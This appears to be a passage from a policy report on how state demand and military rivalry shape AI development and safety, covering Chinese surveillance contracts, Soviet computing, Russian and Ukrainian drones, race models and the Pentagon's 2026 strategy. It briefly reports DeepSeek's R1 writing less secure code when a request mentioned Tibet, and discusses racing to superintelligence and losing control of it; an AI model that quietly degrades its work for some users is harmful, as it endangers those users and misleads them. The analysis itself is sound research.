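In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2022), Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman tested whether this happens. They identified 7,837 Chinese facial-recognition firms and matched them with government contracts from 2013 to 2019. One contract, with a police department in Heilongjiang province, required a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. Any contract also brings money, reputation and connections, so the economists compared two groups of firms that had won police contracts. One group's first contract came from an area with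 many surveillance cameras per person, and the other's from an area with few.

Over the next three years, the firms with more data released about 1.9 more commercial products each than the other firms, a difference equal to 20.2% of their output before the contract. They also released 2.9 more products for government. The two groups had developed in parallel before the contracts, which supports the conclusion that the data caused the difference. The number of products is a crude measure. The program that sorted products into commercial and government software had a median accuracy of only 72%, although changing its settings hardly affected the results.

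In *Discussion of Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021)*, Bombardini (2021) noted that the results in an early draft of their paper implied that firms could immediately reuse everything they gained from police work. She suggested splitting the sample by how easily firms could do this. She also asked why the government gives such valuable contracts to only a few lucky firms, and whether it restricts how they use the data. In the 2021 version of the paper, Beraja and colleagues warned that surveillance demand may distort innovation and crowd out other uses of resources.

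*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, later found little sign of such crowding out in its study of police contracts awarded after local unrest. Firms that won these contracts released about 10 more software products within two years, an increase of 48.6%, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Firms without contracts did not measurably suffer, even in the same places. If state demand drained engineers from civilian AI, the shortage should have shown up in those firms.

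All of this concerns police work. Faces on street cameras look much like faces in shops, so the police data has an obvious commercial use. A recording of a submarine has hardly any civilian use, and an army is more likely than a police department to forbid civilian use of its data. Street video is also no substitute for the text that language models mainly learn from. The contracts predate most American restrictions on the industry. The United States put several of China's largest facial-recognition firms on its export blacklist only in October 2019, so the two studies cannot show how well a sanctioned firm would do.

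### Why Soviet computing fell behind

The Soviet Union gave its armed forces priority for decades while under Western export controls. By 1985 it trailed the United States in every field of general-purpose computing, by about three years in internal memory and more than ten in fast magnetic storage, according to the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985). The agency thought priority military and civilian projects had enough computers, while other users faced shortages and delays. Time magazine reported that Aeroflot, the state airline, bought two American machines in 1975 to handle international flight bookings but had not yet computerised domestic ones.

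Military secrecy was one cause of the Soviet lag in computing. Soviet institutes compartmentalised information, especially if it had possible military uses, so they often repeated one another's work without knowing it. The CIA also blamed central planning, production quotas that rewarded quantity over quality, and managers who gained nothing by taking risks. American military research was secret too, yet the United States led in computing, and American manufacturers also had a large civilian market.

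A large civilian market improves chips as well as paying for them. American manufacturers said that large production runs had quickly shown them which steps were spoiling chips. Manufacturers cannot find these faults the same way when an army orders only a few thousand chips for missiles. In 1983 the non-communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was a hundred to a thousand times smaller.

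The decision to copy IBM is another common explanation. In 1967 the ministry responsible for computers asked the engineer V. K. Levin to lead the preliminary design of a new family of computers called Ryad. Levin recalls in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that rival institutes were each defending their own designs and that Soviet civilian software had barely begun. IBM's System/360 was a family of computers that could all run the same programs. Translated IBM manuals were on sale in ordinary Soviet bookshops, and an exact copy could run IBM's software at once. The government made the final decision to copy the System/360 at the end of 1969.

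Levin is defending a decision he helped to make, but the software gap did exist before the copying, which supports him. Copying did make it hard to catch up, because a country that waits for each new product before starting work stays behind. Soviet versions of American microprocessors appeared four to seven years after the originals.

Export controls made this worse, but some Western technology still got through. The American embargo kept IBM itself out of the Soviet market. The Soviet government considered licences from Britain's ICL and Germany's Siemens, but it did not provide the foreign currency in time. The CIA's Office of Economic Research found that the United States, France, Britain and Japan had supplied machinery for making Ryad components. It also found that the Soviet Union had acquired much Western chip-making technology despite the rules of CoCom, the committee through which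 Western governments coordinated their controls.

Imports did not always solve the problem either. In December 1976 a Japanese firm handed over a complete factory in Yerevan for making plated-wire memory, which resists radiation. The plant was meant to produce 120 million bits a year but made fewer than eight million in its first 18 months, reportedly because Soviet metals were of poor quality. The Japanese firm had already stopped making this kind of memory itself in 1976.

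The CIA did not list export controls among the causes of the lag, but it expected that buying whole factories or production know-how abroad would temporarily narrow particular gaps. The controls must therefore have had some effect. They dated from the start of the Cold War, so there is no earlier period to compare. The planned economy and the lack of ordinary customers probably explain most of the lag, and secrecy added to it. Copying was largely a response to an existing weakness, which the controls made harder to overcome.

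### Who gains in Russia

Unlike the Soviet Union, Russia has private technology companies and civilian customers. CSIS found that Russia's best military AI comes from dual-use firms such as the maker of the Lancet drone.

This shows that civilian business can help the army, but it doesn't show the reverse. Good engineers may attract both kinds of customer, in which case a firm serves two markets partly because of its quality.

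The Russian government also hopes that military drone work will benefit civilian industry. Its draft strategy for unmanned aviation aims to raise production to about 130,000 aircraft a year by 2030 and 350,000 by 2035. It also includes plans for test ranges and a digital traffic system so that civilian drones can fly in large numbers. A company that learned to build drones for the war could then sell them to farms or oil companies. This is plausible because the same airframe, camera and navigation software can serve both military and civilian uses, but that technology would do little for a chatbot.

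Others argue that the war is depriving civilian AI of resources. Buksha reports that planned funding from outside the state budget fell from 160 billion roubles in the 2019 plan to 14 billion in the 2023 plan, a steeper cut than in federal funding. These figures cannot cover all private spending, since the national strategy gives a much higher figure for companies' yearly AI investment. They are presumably what companies and other non-state funders were expected to contribute to the government's programme, so the fall suggests that the programme shrank, not that companies stopped investing.

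T-invariant's *"Sovereign" Means Military* argues that the war holds back Russian AI in general while speeding up military models. It suggests that without the war Russia might have had the money to compete in large-scale computing. It estimates that the war costs Russia about $100 billion a year, as much as the American Stargate data-centre project planned to spend annually. But in 2019, before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Russian government planned to spend less than $1 billion of federal money on AI over about five years, so most of the money saved by not fighting would probably have gone elsewhere.

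Sanctions did more obvious damage. Before the invasion, Sberbank could order Nvidia chips, and it connected its Christofari supercomputer to Microsoft's cloud when it needed more capacity. It lost this access because of the invasion, not because the army was using the chips. Emigration and high interest rates hurt civilian AI at the same time, so total funding or research output cannot show the effect of military demand alone.

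The Russian army's drones hardly compete with Sberbank for chips, but the army does compete for skilled people and research computers. The Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology and ITMO University have set up centres that specialise in drone swarms. Katerina Tikhonova, Putin's daughter and the head of Moscow State University's AI institute, named drones and the oil and gas industry as uses for the university's new supercomputer. Military demand has therefore probably strengthened Russian machine vision and navigation, set back other research somewhat, and done little for language models.

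### Battlefield data and Ukraine

The war gives Russian developers video of real vehicles under camouflage, smoke and jamming, which no peacetime laboratory could produce. Ukraine gets the same kind of data under a different political system. Ukrainians elected their president and parliament in competitive votes in 2019, though martial law postponed the elections due in 2023 and 2024.

Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian non-profit system that gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had collected two million hours of footage since 2022. In January 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, said Ukraine would let its allies train AI on battlefield data. China is at least as authoritarian as Russia and much better at AI, but it has no comparable recordings. Whether a state has this data therefore seems to depend on whether it has fought a war, not on its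 type of regime.

Ukraine's apparent lead over Russia in military AI is weak evidence that democracy helps, because Ukraine also gets Western money and expertise. T-invariant points out that Ukraine needs only money to buy Nvidia's small drone computers, while Russia has to get around sanctions. As the smaller side, Ukraine also had more reason to take risks on new weapons. Central control might partly explain how Russia can spread a successful idea quickly through its forces, but a democratic army can also impose common training in wartime.

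The value of battlefield data to civilian AI depends on whether anyone can reuse it, as with the Chinese police video. Few civilian customers will pay for software that recognises tanks from above. But a program that navigates without satellites could guide survey or delivery drones, and one that spots mines could be useful in Ukraine for decades. Ukrainian firms can offer such products to Western buyers. Sanctions close most of those markets to Russian firms, so Russia is likely to get less civilian benefit from similar experience.

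### Surveillance, direction and censorship

The argument that authoritarian rule helps AI rests mainly on China. Li Keqiang, then the premier, said in 2019 that government agencies controlled 80% of the country's data, and companies cannot easily collect a substitute for police video. A government that fears protest also has a strong reason to keep buying surveillance AI, which gives the firms a steady customer. Beraja and colleagues found that local authorities bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that weather that normally brings people out to protest then had less effect where the police had bought more of it.

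The economists describe most of the new products as small inventions, and they do not claim that repression is the main source of Chinese AI innovation. They also point out that DARPA, the American military research agency, produced commercial technology, including the internet. In any country, political direction can help concentrate money on a promising field or lead to too much being spent on the wrong one, as it did under Soviet planners. Officials with few critics may take longer to notice the mistake.

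Political control can also discourage the people a country needs. According to the CIA, some Soviet officials worried that computers could serve "antirevolutionary activity" and weaken the state's hold on information. They restricted access, so fewer people learned to use computers. Beraja and colleagues note that the Chinese authorities detained Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, for months after he angered the Communist Party. Such treatment gives other entrepreneurs reason to be careful.

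Censorship affects language models directly. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require its output to uphold "core socialist values", and a 2024 technical standard sets targets for refusing forbidden questions. Complying takes developers time and may have side effects. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote insecure code in 19% of ordinary tests but in about 27% when the request mentioned that the customer was in Tibet. CrowdStrike suspected that political training was responsible but could not prove it.

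In Russia, fear of foreign ideas has become an argument for funding domestic models. At a meeting with Putin in November 2024, Ruslan Yunusov, a co-founder of the Russian Quantum Center, warned that AI could implant foreign ideologies in young people. Putin agreed that foreign platforms shape how people see the world and called for "sovereign" AI, praising Sberbank and Yandex. Favouring domestic AI may give Russian developers a protected market, but it doesn't give them better chips or more staff, and customers without alternatives put less pressure on them to improve.

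Censorship has evidently not kept China from coming close to the frontier. A model can be excellent at mathematics and programming while avoiding questions about Tiananmen Square. Censorship probably hurts performance more when the task itself involves a forbidden subject. The PLA wants software that predicts unrest, and if that software were trained mainly on Chinese sources, censors would already have removed much of the evidence from its training data.

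## How rivalry changes the incentive to invest in safety

Money, engineers and data largely determine how fast a country can develop military AI, but its rivals influence how carefully it does so. A government that expects an enemy to field a new weapon soon may skip tests it would otherwise run, and the enemy may then do the same.

### The security dilemma

When a state arms to protect itself, its neighbours may feel less safe because they cannot be sure what the weapons are for. If they arm in response, everyone may end up poorer and in more danger, even if nobody wanted to attack. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. If one state does plan to attack, the others are right to arm, but they may not be able to tell whether it does. Russia claims that its military AI is a response to NATO's experiments, as a state in a security dilemma might, but other states are unlikely to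 see its weapons as defensive after it invaded Ukraine.

AI makes the dilemma worse because outsiders cannot count it as they can aircraft or missiles, and tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Two governments may therefore disagree about which is ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply this reasoning to the United States and China. They warn that a country racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could lose the race, provoke a war or lose control of what it builds. They also think China does not yet appear bent on such a race. If they are right, the United States might prompt China to race by racing first.

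Others read the Chinese evidence differently. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued that a pause by the United States alone would give China an enormous advantage. The institute cited Alibaba's chief executive, who had announced a roadmap towards superintelligence and investments of more than $53 billion. A company's plan is weak evidence of what a government intends, but a worried American official may treat them as much the same.

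### The race model

The security dilemma explains why states hurry, but not how much safety they would give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) addresses that question with a simple mathematical model in which several teams, which could be companies or states, compete to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins and builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts every team equally.

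A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, the team does not care who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader's advantage is Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the trailing team can win only by setting its own safety just below s − Δ. It then has two options:

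- undercut the leader and win, which is worth almost s − Δ;
- let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e).

The trailing team gains by undercutting if

s − Δ > s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

Giving up all precautions is worth one unit of capability. Suppose the leader's advantage is 0.3 of a unit. At e = 1, it can hold a safety level of only 0.3, so the probability of disaster is 70%. At e = 0.5, it can hold 0.6, and the probability falls to 40%. The trailing team could then win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, which would be worth about 0.3 to it. But letting the leader win is also worth 0.3 to the trailing team (0.6 × 0.5), so it gains nothing by undercutting. If e is 0.3 or less, the leader can take full precautions.

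In this version of the model, the more capable team always wins, but the possibility of being overtaken is enough to make it cut its precautions.

### Fear of a rival and the size of the lead

A government that sees its rival as aggressive expects to suffer more if the rival wins, perhaps because the rival would use its AI to invade or coerce others. This raises e and lowers safety. Export controls that widen the leader's advantage, Δ, increase safety. At e = 1, increasing Δ from 0.3 to 0.5 would reduce the probability of disaster from 70% to 50%.

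The same controls might also raise e, if the country they target concludes that its rival wants to hold it back permanently. If they increase Δ from 0.3 to 0.4 but also increase e from 0.6 to 0.8, the leader's safety stays at 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their result for two teams depends only on the trailing team's enmity, because that team decides whether to cut safety to overtake the leader. If the United States leads, the precautions it can take therefore depend on how much China fears an American victory. American fear of a Chinese victory would matter if the United States were behind, or thought it was. A leading country that wanted to take more precautions without being overtaken would have to make its rival less afraid of its victory, whereas Western debate concentrates on how dangerous a Chinese or Russian victory would be.

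Fear of the technology strengthens the incentive to take precautions. Enmity (e) in this model is measured relative to a disaster, so the worse a disaster would be for a state, the lower e is. For example, if a state values winning at 1, losing at 0 and a disaster at −4, then e is 0.2 on the scale of Armstrong and colleagues, and a leader with an advantage of 0.3 can take full precautions.

Roussel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a model of two states that can either pause or race. They assume, based on surveys of experts, that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both states fear a catastrophe enough, both pause. If neither does, both race, especially when they are nearly level. At intermediate levels of fear, each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same, or the leader may pause while the trailing state gambles on overtaking it. Roussel and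 colleagues cite expert statements, government actions and opinion polls as evidence that fear of losing control of AI is growing, but polls are a poor guide to what the governments of Russia and China believe.

### What teams know and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also examined what happens when teams know less about one another. They assumed that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, the teams tend to differ so much in capability that cutting precautions rarely changes who wins. For an enmity of 0.5, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

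| Maximum capability (μ) | Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 60% | 82% | 73% |
| 0.4 | 5 | 84% | 89% | 87% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

The risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team then cannot tell whether cutting precautions would win it the race. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the largest risks, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When all teams know each other's capabilities, even a very capable leader cuts precautions if the second team is close behind. Keeping capabilities secret is therefore safer than sharing them when capability matters a lot to winning, but it can be more dangerous when capability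 matters little and enmity between teams is low.

Adding teams usually increases the danger, partly because the best two are then likely to be closer in capability. The exception is when capabilities are secret and μ is high. Five teams are less likely than two to all be weak, so the probability of disaster in that case falls from 3% to 1%.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that competition among more firms is more dangerous. In the model, firms split limited resources between speed and safety, and they put a larger share into speed when there are more firms. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though they should expect success to leave them worse off. This could happen among firms in a single country, so removing a foreign rival would not necessarily end the race.

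### Luck, openness and regime type

In real research, the better team sometimes loses. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the race model. They call a race "decisive" if a small lead makes victory much more likely. Under their formula, a state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 62% of the time when decisiveness is 5, and more than 99% when it is 50. As decisiveness grows without limit, their result for known capabilities approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues, s = Δ/e.

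More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in precautions then greatly increases a state's chance of winning. Decisiveness also changes the effect of openness. In the paper's main example, states are safer knowing each other's capabilities if decisiveness is below about 6, and safer not knowing if it is above that. When decisiveness is low, luck matters a lot, so even a state that sees its rival close behind gains little by cutting precautions.

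They illustrate this with the first atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium required ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would help, and scientists in several countries still published important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain that a bomb was possible, and the United States was spending heavily on it. It tested the bomb in 1945 although some physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which their calculations had shown to be improbable. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. The case fits the theory well, but they chose it to illustrate their model, so it is weak evidence that the model predicts how states behave.

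Emery-Xu and colleagues also separate two sources of enmity: a state may hate its rival, or the technology may make losing very harmful. They think states would be unlikely to skip many safety precautions when developing a new fighter jet or tank, even against a bitter rival, because coming second would do them little harm. By the same reasoning, much less is at stake in a race to improve drones than in a race to build superintelligence.

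They assume that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, based on research finding that democracies take more care to reduce casualties in war. In their model, an autocracy therefore takes fewer precautions, and a democracy takes fewer when racing against an autocracy than against another democracy. Aggression affects safety differently from authoritarian rule. Authoritarian rulers may lose less from a disaster, while a state's aggression gives its rivals more to lose if it wins. An aggressive state could therefore frighten its rivals into taking fewer precautions even if it is a democracy, while a peaceful autocracy could be careless without frightening anyone.

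### Cheaper safety and frustrated rivals

Making a dangerous technology safer may not reduce the danger, as Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) show in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In their model, two states repeatedly choose whether to deploy a technology, deploy a weaker version that is safer but gives them less chance of winning, or wait until they understand the technology better.

In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20%, both wait, and if the trailing state catches up, they deploy only a weaker version. Safety research that reduced the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore make a disaster more likely, because both states would start using the most powerful version, which they had previously considered too dangerous. Further reductions would lower the risk again.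 At higher enmity, states are already willing to use more dangerous versions, so safety research is more likely to help.

Stafford and colleagues also find that a gap between rivals can be more dangerous than a tie when enmity is high and the trailing state is fairly capable. Such a state has a real chance of winning with the version it already has, so it may gamble on that version before it understands the risks. If it caught up, it could achieve the same performance more safely. A state too far behind to have a real chance of winning has no reason to gamble.

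Export controls that leave China slightly behind but still capable might make it more willing to take risks, which weakens the safety case for them. Only a much larger gap would remove that temptation. Russia is probably too far behind in general-purpose models to take risks in the hope of winning with one, but it is close enough to Ukraine in drones to have a reason to hurry. Stafford and colleagues caution against concluding that outsiders should widen or narrow such gaps, since reducing enmity may work better.

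Some experimental evidence supports the idea that falling behind encourages risk. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a race game in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half steps. Unsafe choices also brought a larger immediate payoff, but they raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying the race, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

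The researchers had expected people to play more safely when the maximum was higher, but they found no significant difference between 60% and 90%. They then looked for other patterns and found that people were more likely to choose unsafely after their opponent had done so, or when they were behind. The effect of the opponent's choice was clear, but the effect of being behind was much less certain because it was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the full analysis. People playing a short game also have less to lose than a government, and they have no generals or engineers who might object to their choices.

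### One winner, one prize

All of these models simplify. An important assumption in Armstrong and colleagues' model is that there is a finish line and whoever crosses it first gains a lasting advantage. Rendall and colleagues think that superintelligence could give one state a decisive advantage, but they cite scholars who are less worried. Some of these scholars argue that countermeasures could defeat an attempt to neutralise a country's nuclear weapons, even one planned by a superintelligence. Others argue that espionage could make any lead short-lived. If coming second is less harmful than governments think, they are giving up safety for a smaller advantage than they expect. They may still race if they believe that the winner will gain a lasting advantage.

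When a race has no finish line, states can respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that earn profits continuously and can speed up or pause whenever they like. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible when the more advanced company gets ahead of it. If the danger is low, the companies race. If it is moderate, they may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, because each would do better by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

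They also find that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company that can hide its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of teams' progress usually makes a race more dangerous, but they studied a single race, in which a team that sees its rival close behind has a reason to cut precautions. In a continuing competition, speeding up is less attractive if rivals can see it and respond. The case for openness about military AI therefore depends largely on whether the competition has an end.

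States might rush even if they did not care about winning, because each bears only part of the harm that its haste could cause. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate this effect from competition to win, using a model of three AI companies. In Gan's main example, the companies get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that limited their research, they would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4%. Gan attributes 65% of the difference in risk to competition to win and the rest to the companies' neglect of harm to one another. These figures are illustrative, and competition's large share results partly from Gan's choice to set its strength so that the companies would devote half their computing power to research.

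Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the competition with China is not a race and would not be worth running if it were. AI Impacts, a research group, compares AI developers to cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can get one, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. The comparison is a good argument against wanting to win whatever the risk, but a race can continue even when it is bad for everyone in it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams that know they are exactly level take no safety precautions if there is any enmity between them, although both would be better off if both took full precautions.

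*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. The experts rated competition between developers or states among the five most severe of 24 AI risks, and on average gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, so the experts may have had very different outcomes in mind when they made their estimates.

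### Whether safety always costs speed

In the race model, every precaution slows a team down. This is often true of testing and of waiting before release, but some precautions also improve performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of AI models that write out their reasoning before they answer, which helps them solve harder problems and makes them easier for people to oversee. A developer would adopt such a method even if it cared only about winning. The race model is therefore best applied only to precautions that put a team at a disadvantage. Research that reduces that disadvantage could ease the conflict between speed and safety, subject to the warning from Stafford and colleagues.

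This leads to a serious objection to applying the model to weapons. Armies compete continuously, and a weapon that doesn't work puts its army at a disadvantage. Russia and Ukraine keep changing their drones, and neither will win the war just by being first with a new target lock. A drone that loses its target wastes money, and one that attacks its own side kills people and makes soldiers reluctant to use it. On this view, competition gives developers who test thoroughly an advantage over careless ones.

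*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) calls it "plausible but highly conditional" that war could encourage armed forces to deploy poorly controlled AI in a hurry. This depends on how much speed and capability they would lose by making AI safer, and on whether they value these more than reliability and predictability.

The objection holds for failures that hurt the user soon and often, but a weapon can be reliable in battle and still be unsafe. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia had no radio link, which made it harder to jam but also more dangerous to bystanders. Competition gives an army a reason to fix faults that make its weapons miss, but little reason to protect enemy civilians unless their deaths also harm the army. The race model may even be too optimistic here, because in it a disaster hurts the winner as much as everyone else.

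Armies at war also accept many accidents among their own people if they think speed will save them. Stafford and colleagues cite a figure of more than 15,000 deaths in aviation accidents on American soil during the Second World War, when the American military rapidly replaced its biplanes with more modern aircraft. They find that their main results still hold when a disaster hurts only the state that causes it, so rivalry can also make a state careless with its own people.

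Learning from failure also requires failures that are frequent and survivable. Russian and Ukrainian drone makers get this feedback every day, but the PLA has only exercises, which a defective system could pass for years. Decision-support systems are even harder to test this way. Stafford and colleagues describe a system that analyses intelligence, wrongly predicts an imminent enemy attack and recommends striking first. A commander could use such a system for a decade without discovering the fault, and its first failure might start a war.

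## What rivalry has done to safety practice

The race models explain why rivals might give up precautions, but finding out whether they have requires evidence about real governments and companies. Blaming rivalry for a lapse in safety requires evidence that practice changed, that the people who changed it cited rivalry or very probably had it in mind, and that cost, ideology or the needs of a battle explain the change less well.

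It is hard to show that rivalry has changed safety practice. Armed forces seldom publish how they test weapons, so outsiders often have no record of earlier practice to compare with the present. Officials may cite a foreign threat even when it isn't their motive, because it makes almost any policy easier to defend. In wartime, rivalry is also hard to separate from battlefield need. An army that removes a drone's radio link because the enemy jams it is responding to an enemy, but it would do the same if that enemy had no AI.

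### Russia's defence exemption

On 18 March 2026 the Russian government put forward a draft law on AI. According to CSIS, it would regulate systems by risk, set rules on liability and users' rights, and involve the security services in certifying "trusted" AI. If adopted, it is expected to take effect on 1 September 2027. The draft exempts defence and security, so it would not bind the armed forces. CSIS expects tight civilian oversight alongside "opaque, unconstrained military development".

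The military exemption in Russia's draft AI law is poor evidence that rivalry has weakened safety. The draft would be the country's first general AI law, so the exemption doesn't relieve the army of a duty it already had. The European Union's AI Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Governments normally control weapons through military orders, not through the rules for civilian products. Russia differs from most EU countries mainly in that its parliament, courts and press have little power to question those orders.

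Russian officials were also slow to regulate civilian AI. In February 2025 Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko announced there would be no AI legislation for at least two years. An association of technology businesses helped write the regulatory concept published that August. CSIS attributes the concept's emphasis on access to data and reduced liability to the association's influence, which looks like ordinary lobbying.

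Russia's conduct in combat is more troubling. CSIS finds that Russia has kept modifying and deploying the V2U, a drone that probably selects its own targets, despite the civilian casualties it has caused. The Zaporizhzhia strike fits the same pattern. But CSIS says Russia turned to autonomy because of jamming, the loss of satellite navigation and heavy losses, which are all battlefield pressures. Russia also bombards Ukrainian cities with missiles and Shaheds that fly to fixed coordinates, so its willingness to kill civilians doesn't depend on AI or on a race to develop it.

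Russia's draft strategy for unmanned aviation is a small sign of more caution. It includes a national certification regime for AI-enabled autonomous aircraft, which is supposed to hold them to common military and civilian standards. But an army that buys drones from hundreds of suppliers also has reasons other than caution to want common standards.

### Ukraine's move towards autonomous targeting

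The clearest change in practice happened in Ukraine. In January 2023 a Ukrainian officer told the Associated Press that military leaders prohibited fully independent lethal weapons, but that this might change. The test of autonomous drones near Bakhmut came about 18 months later, if the manufacturer's account is true. By 2026 Ukraine was openly testing drones that select targets in Crimea.

Jamming probably explains most of this. Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%, so each hit takes fewer than two drones on average instead of five to ten. Ukraine is also short of soldiers, and Bondar describes its long-term aim as replacing people in direct combat with unmanned systems.

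Those figures concern drones that find their own way to a target, usually one chosen by a human. Letting the software choose the target removes a further safeguard. Ukraine seems to have done this before Russia, while under attack from Russia's larger army. Fear that Russia would do so first may have contributed, but Ukraine's need for drones that work despite jamming is enough to explain the decision.

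Mistakes also harm Ukraine more than they harm Russia. Ukraine regards the people living in Crimea as its own citizens, and a drone that attacks the wrong vehicle near the front may kill Ukrainian soldiers. This should make Ukrainian commanders more careful, although it didn't stop them from testing.

### China's warnings and its deadlines

The Chinese government publicly recommends caution with military AI. On 11 March 2026 the defence ministry warned against using AI for battlefield decisions about lethal force, and said that relying on it too heavily could weaken accountability and ethics in war. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in *PLA Watch #18*, note that the ministry was answering a question about the Pentagon's disputes with American technology companies and its reported use of AI in operations related to Venezuela and Iran. The warning was therefore also a chance to embarrass a rival.

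Articles that PLA authors write for their own officers are somewhat better evidence. Some of them warn of a "Tacitus Trap", a Chinese term for a loss of trust in which people disbelieve an authority even when it is right. If an AI system keeps making mistakes or officers can't understand it, they may stop trusting its advice, and their commander may lose authority too. This writing also calls for clear limits on responsibility and for human supervision, but also for greater autonomy and faster decisions.

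Morris and colleagues go a little too far when they call China's criticism of the United States hypocritical because the PLA will almost certainly use AI in future wars. The Chinese ministry objected to AI in lethal decisions and to a lack of human control, and a country can object to those while using AI to process radar data. The charge would be fair if the PLA fielded weapons that chose their own targets without the human control the ministry demands.

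China also has formal testing regulations, which took effect in February 2022 and require performance tests, operational tests and further assessment once equipment is in service. Doing all this thoroughly seems difficult within the three to six months that many of the PLA's AI contracts allow for delivery. But the tests may come after delivery, and many of the contracts are for small experiments that would not be used in combat.

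The PLA measures itself against the United States, and Morris and colleagues think that American operations in Iran have probably increased its interest in AI, so it has a plausible motive for haste. But there is no comparison over time, such as evidence that the PLA used to allow a year for similar work or has dropped a test that it once required. PLA specialists' published distrust of some AI systems may even be slowing adoption.

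### The Pentagon's 2026 strategy

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War (2026), issued an AI strategy on 9 January. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and tells officials to treat "imperfect alignment" as a smaller risk than moving too slowly.

Several of his instructions could affect safety. Suppliers must be able to deliver the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to test a new model on military tasks. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly may waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Officials must rank projects by speed and impact. Seven "pace-setting" projects, including one on AI agents for battle management, must give their first demonstrations within six months.

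Hegseth lists test and evaluation in a passage about eliminating "blockers". He seems to see testing itself as part of the problem, since the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". But the wording is ambiguous, and removing blockers to testing might only mean giving developers quicker access to test sites. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which he said that barriers in test and evaluation would be treated as "operational risks".

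Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the Pentagon is measuring success by the rate of adoption rather than by reliability or performance. This is mostly right, although the Pentagon's strategy also calls for measures of "mission impact" and for soldiers to try systems in the field and report back within days. Frequent trials can reveal that a drone misses its target, but they are much less likely to reveal that a decision-support system gives bad advice only in a rare crisis.

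The strategy cites rivalry as a reason more plainly than any other official document considered here, but never names China or Russia. It refers only to "adversaries" and "the enemy", and says the United States is ahead of them. In the race model, a lead allows a country to take more precautions. Hegseth wants to extend the lead, and doesn't say how large it would have to be for the military to slow down.

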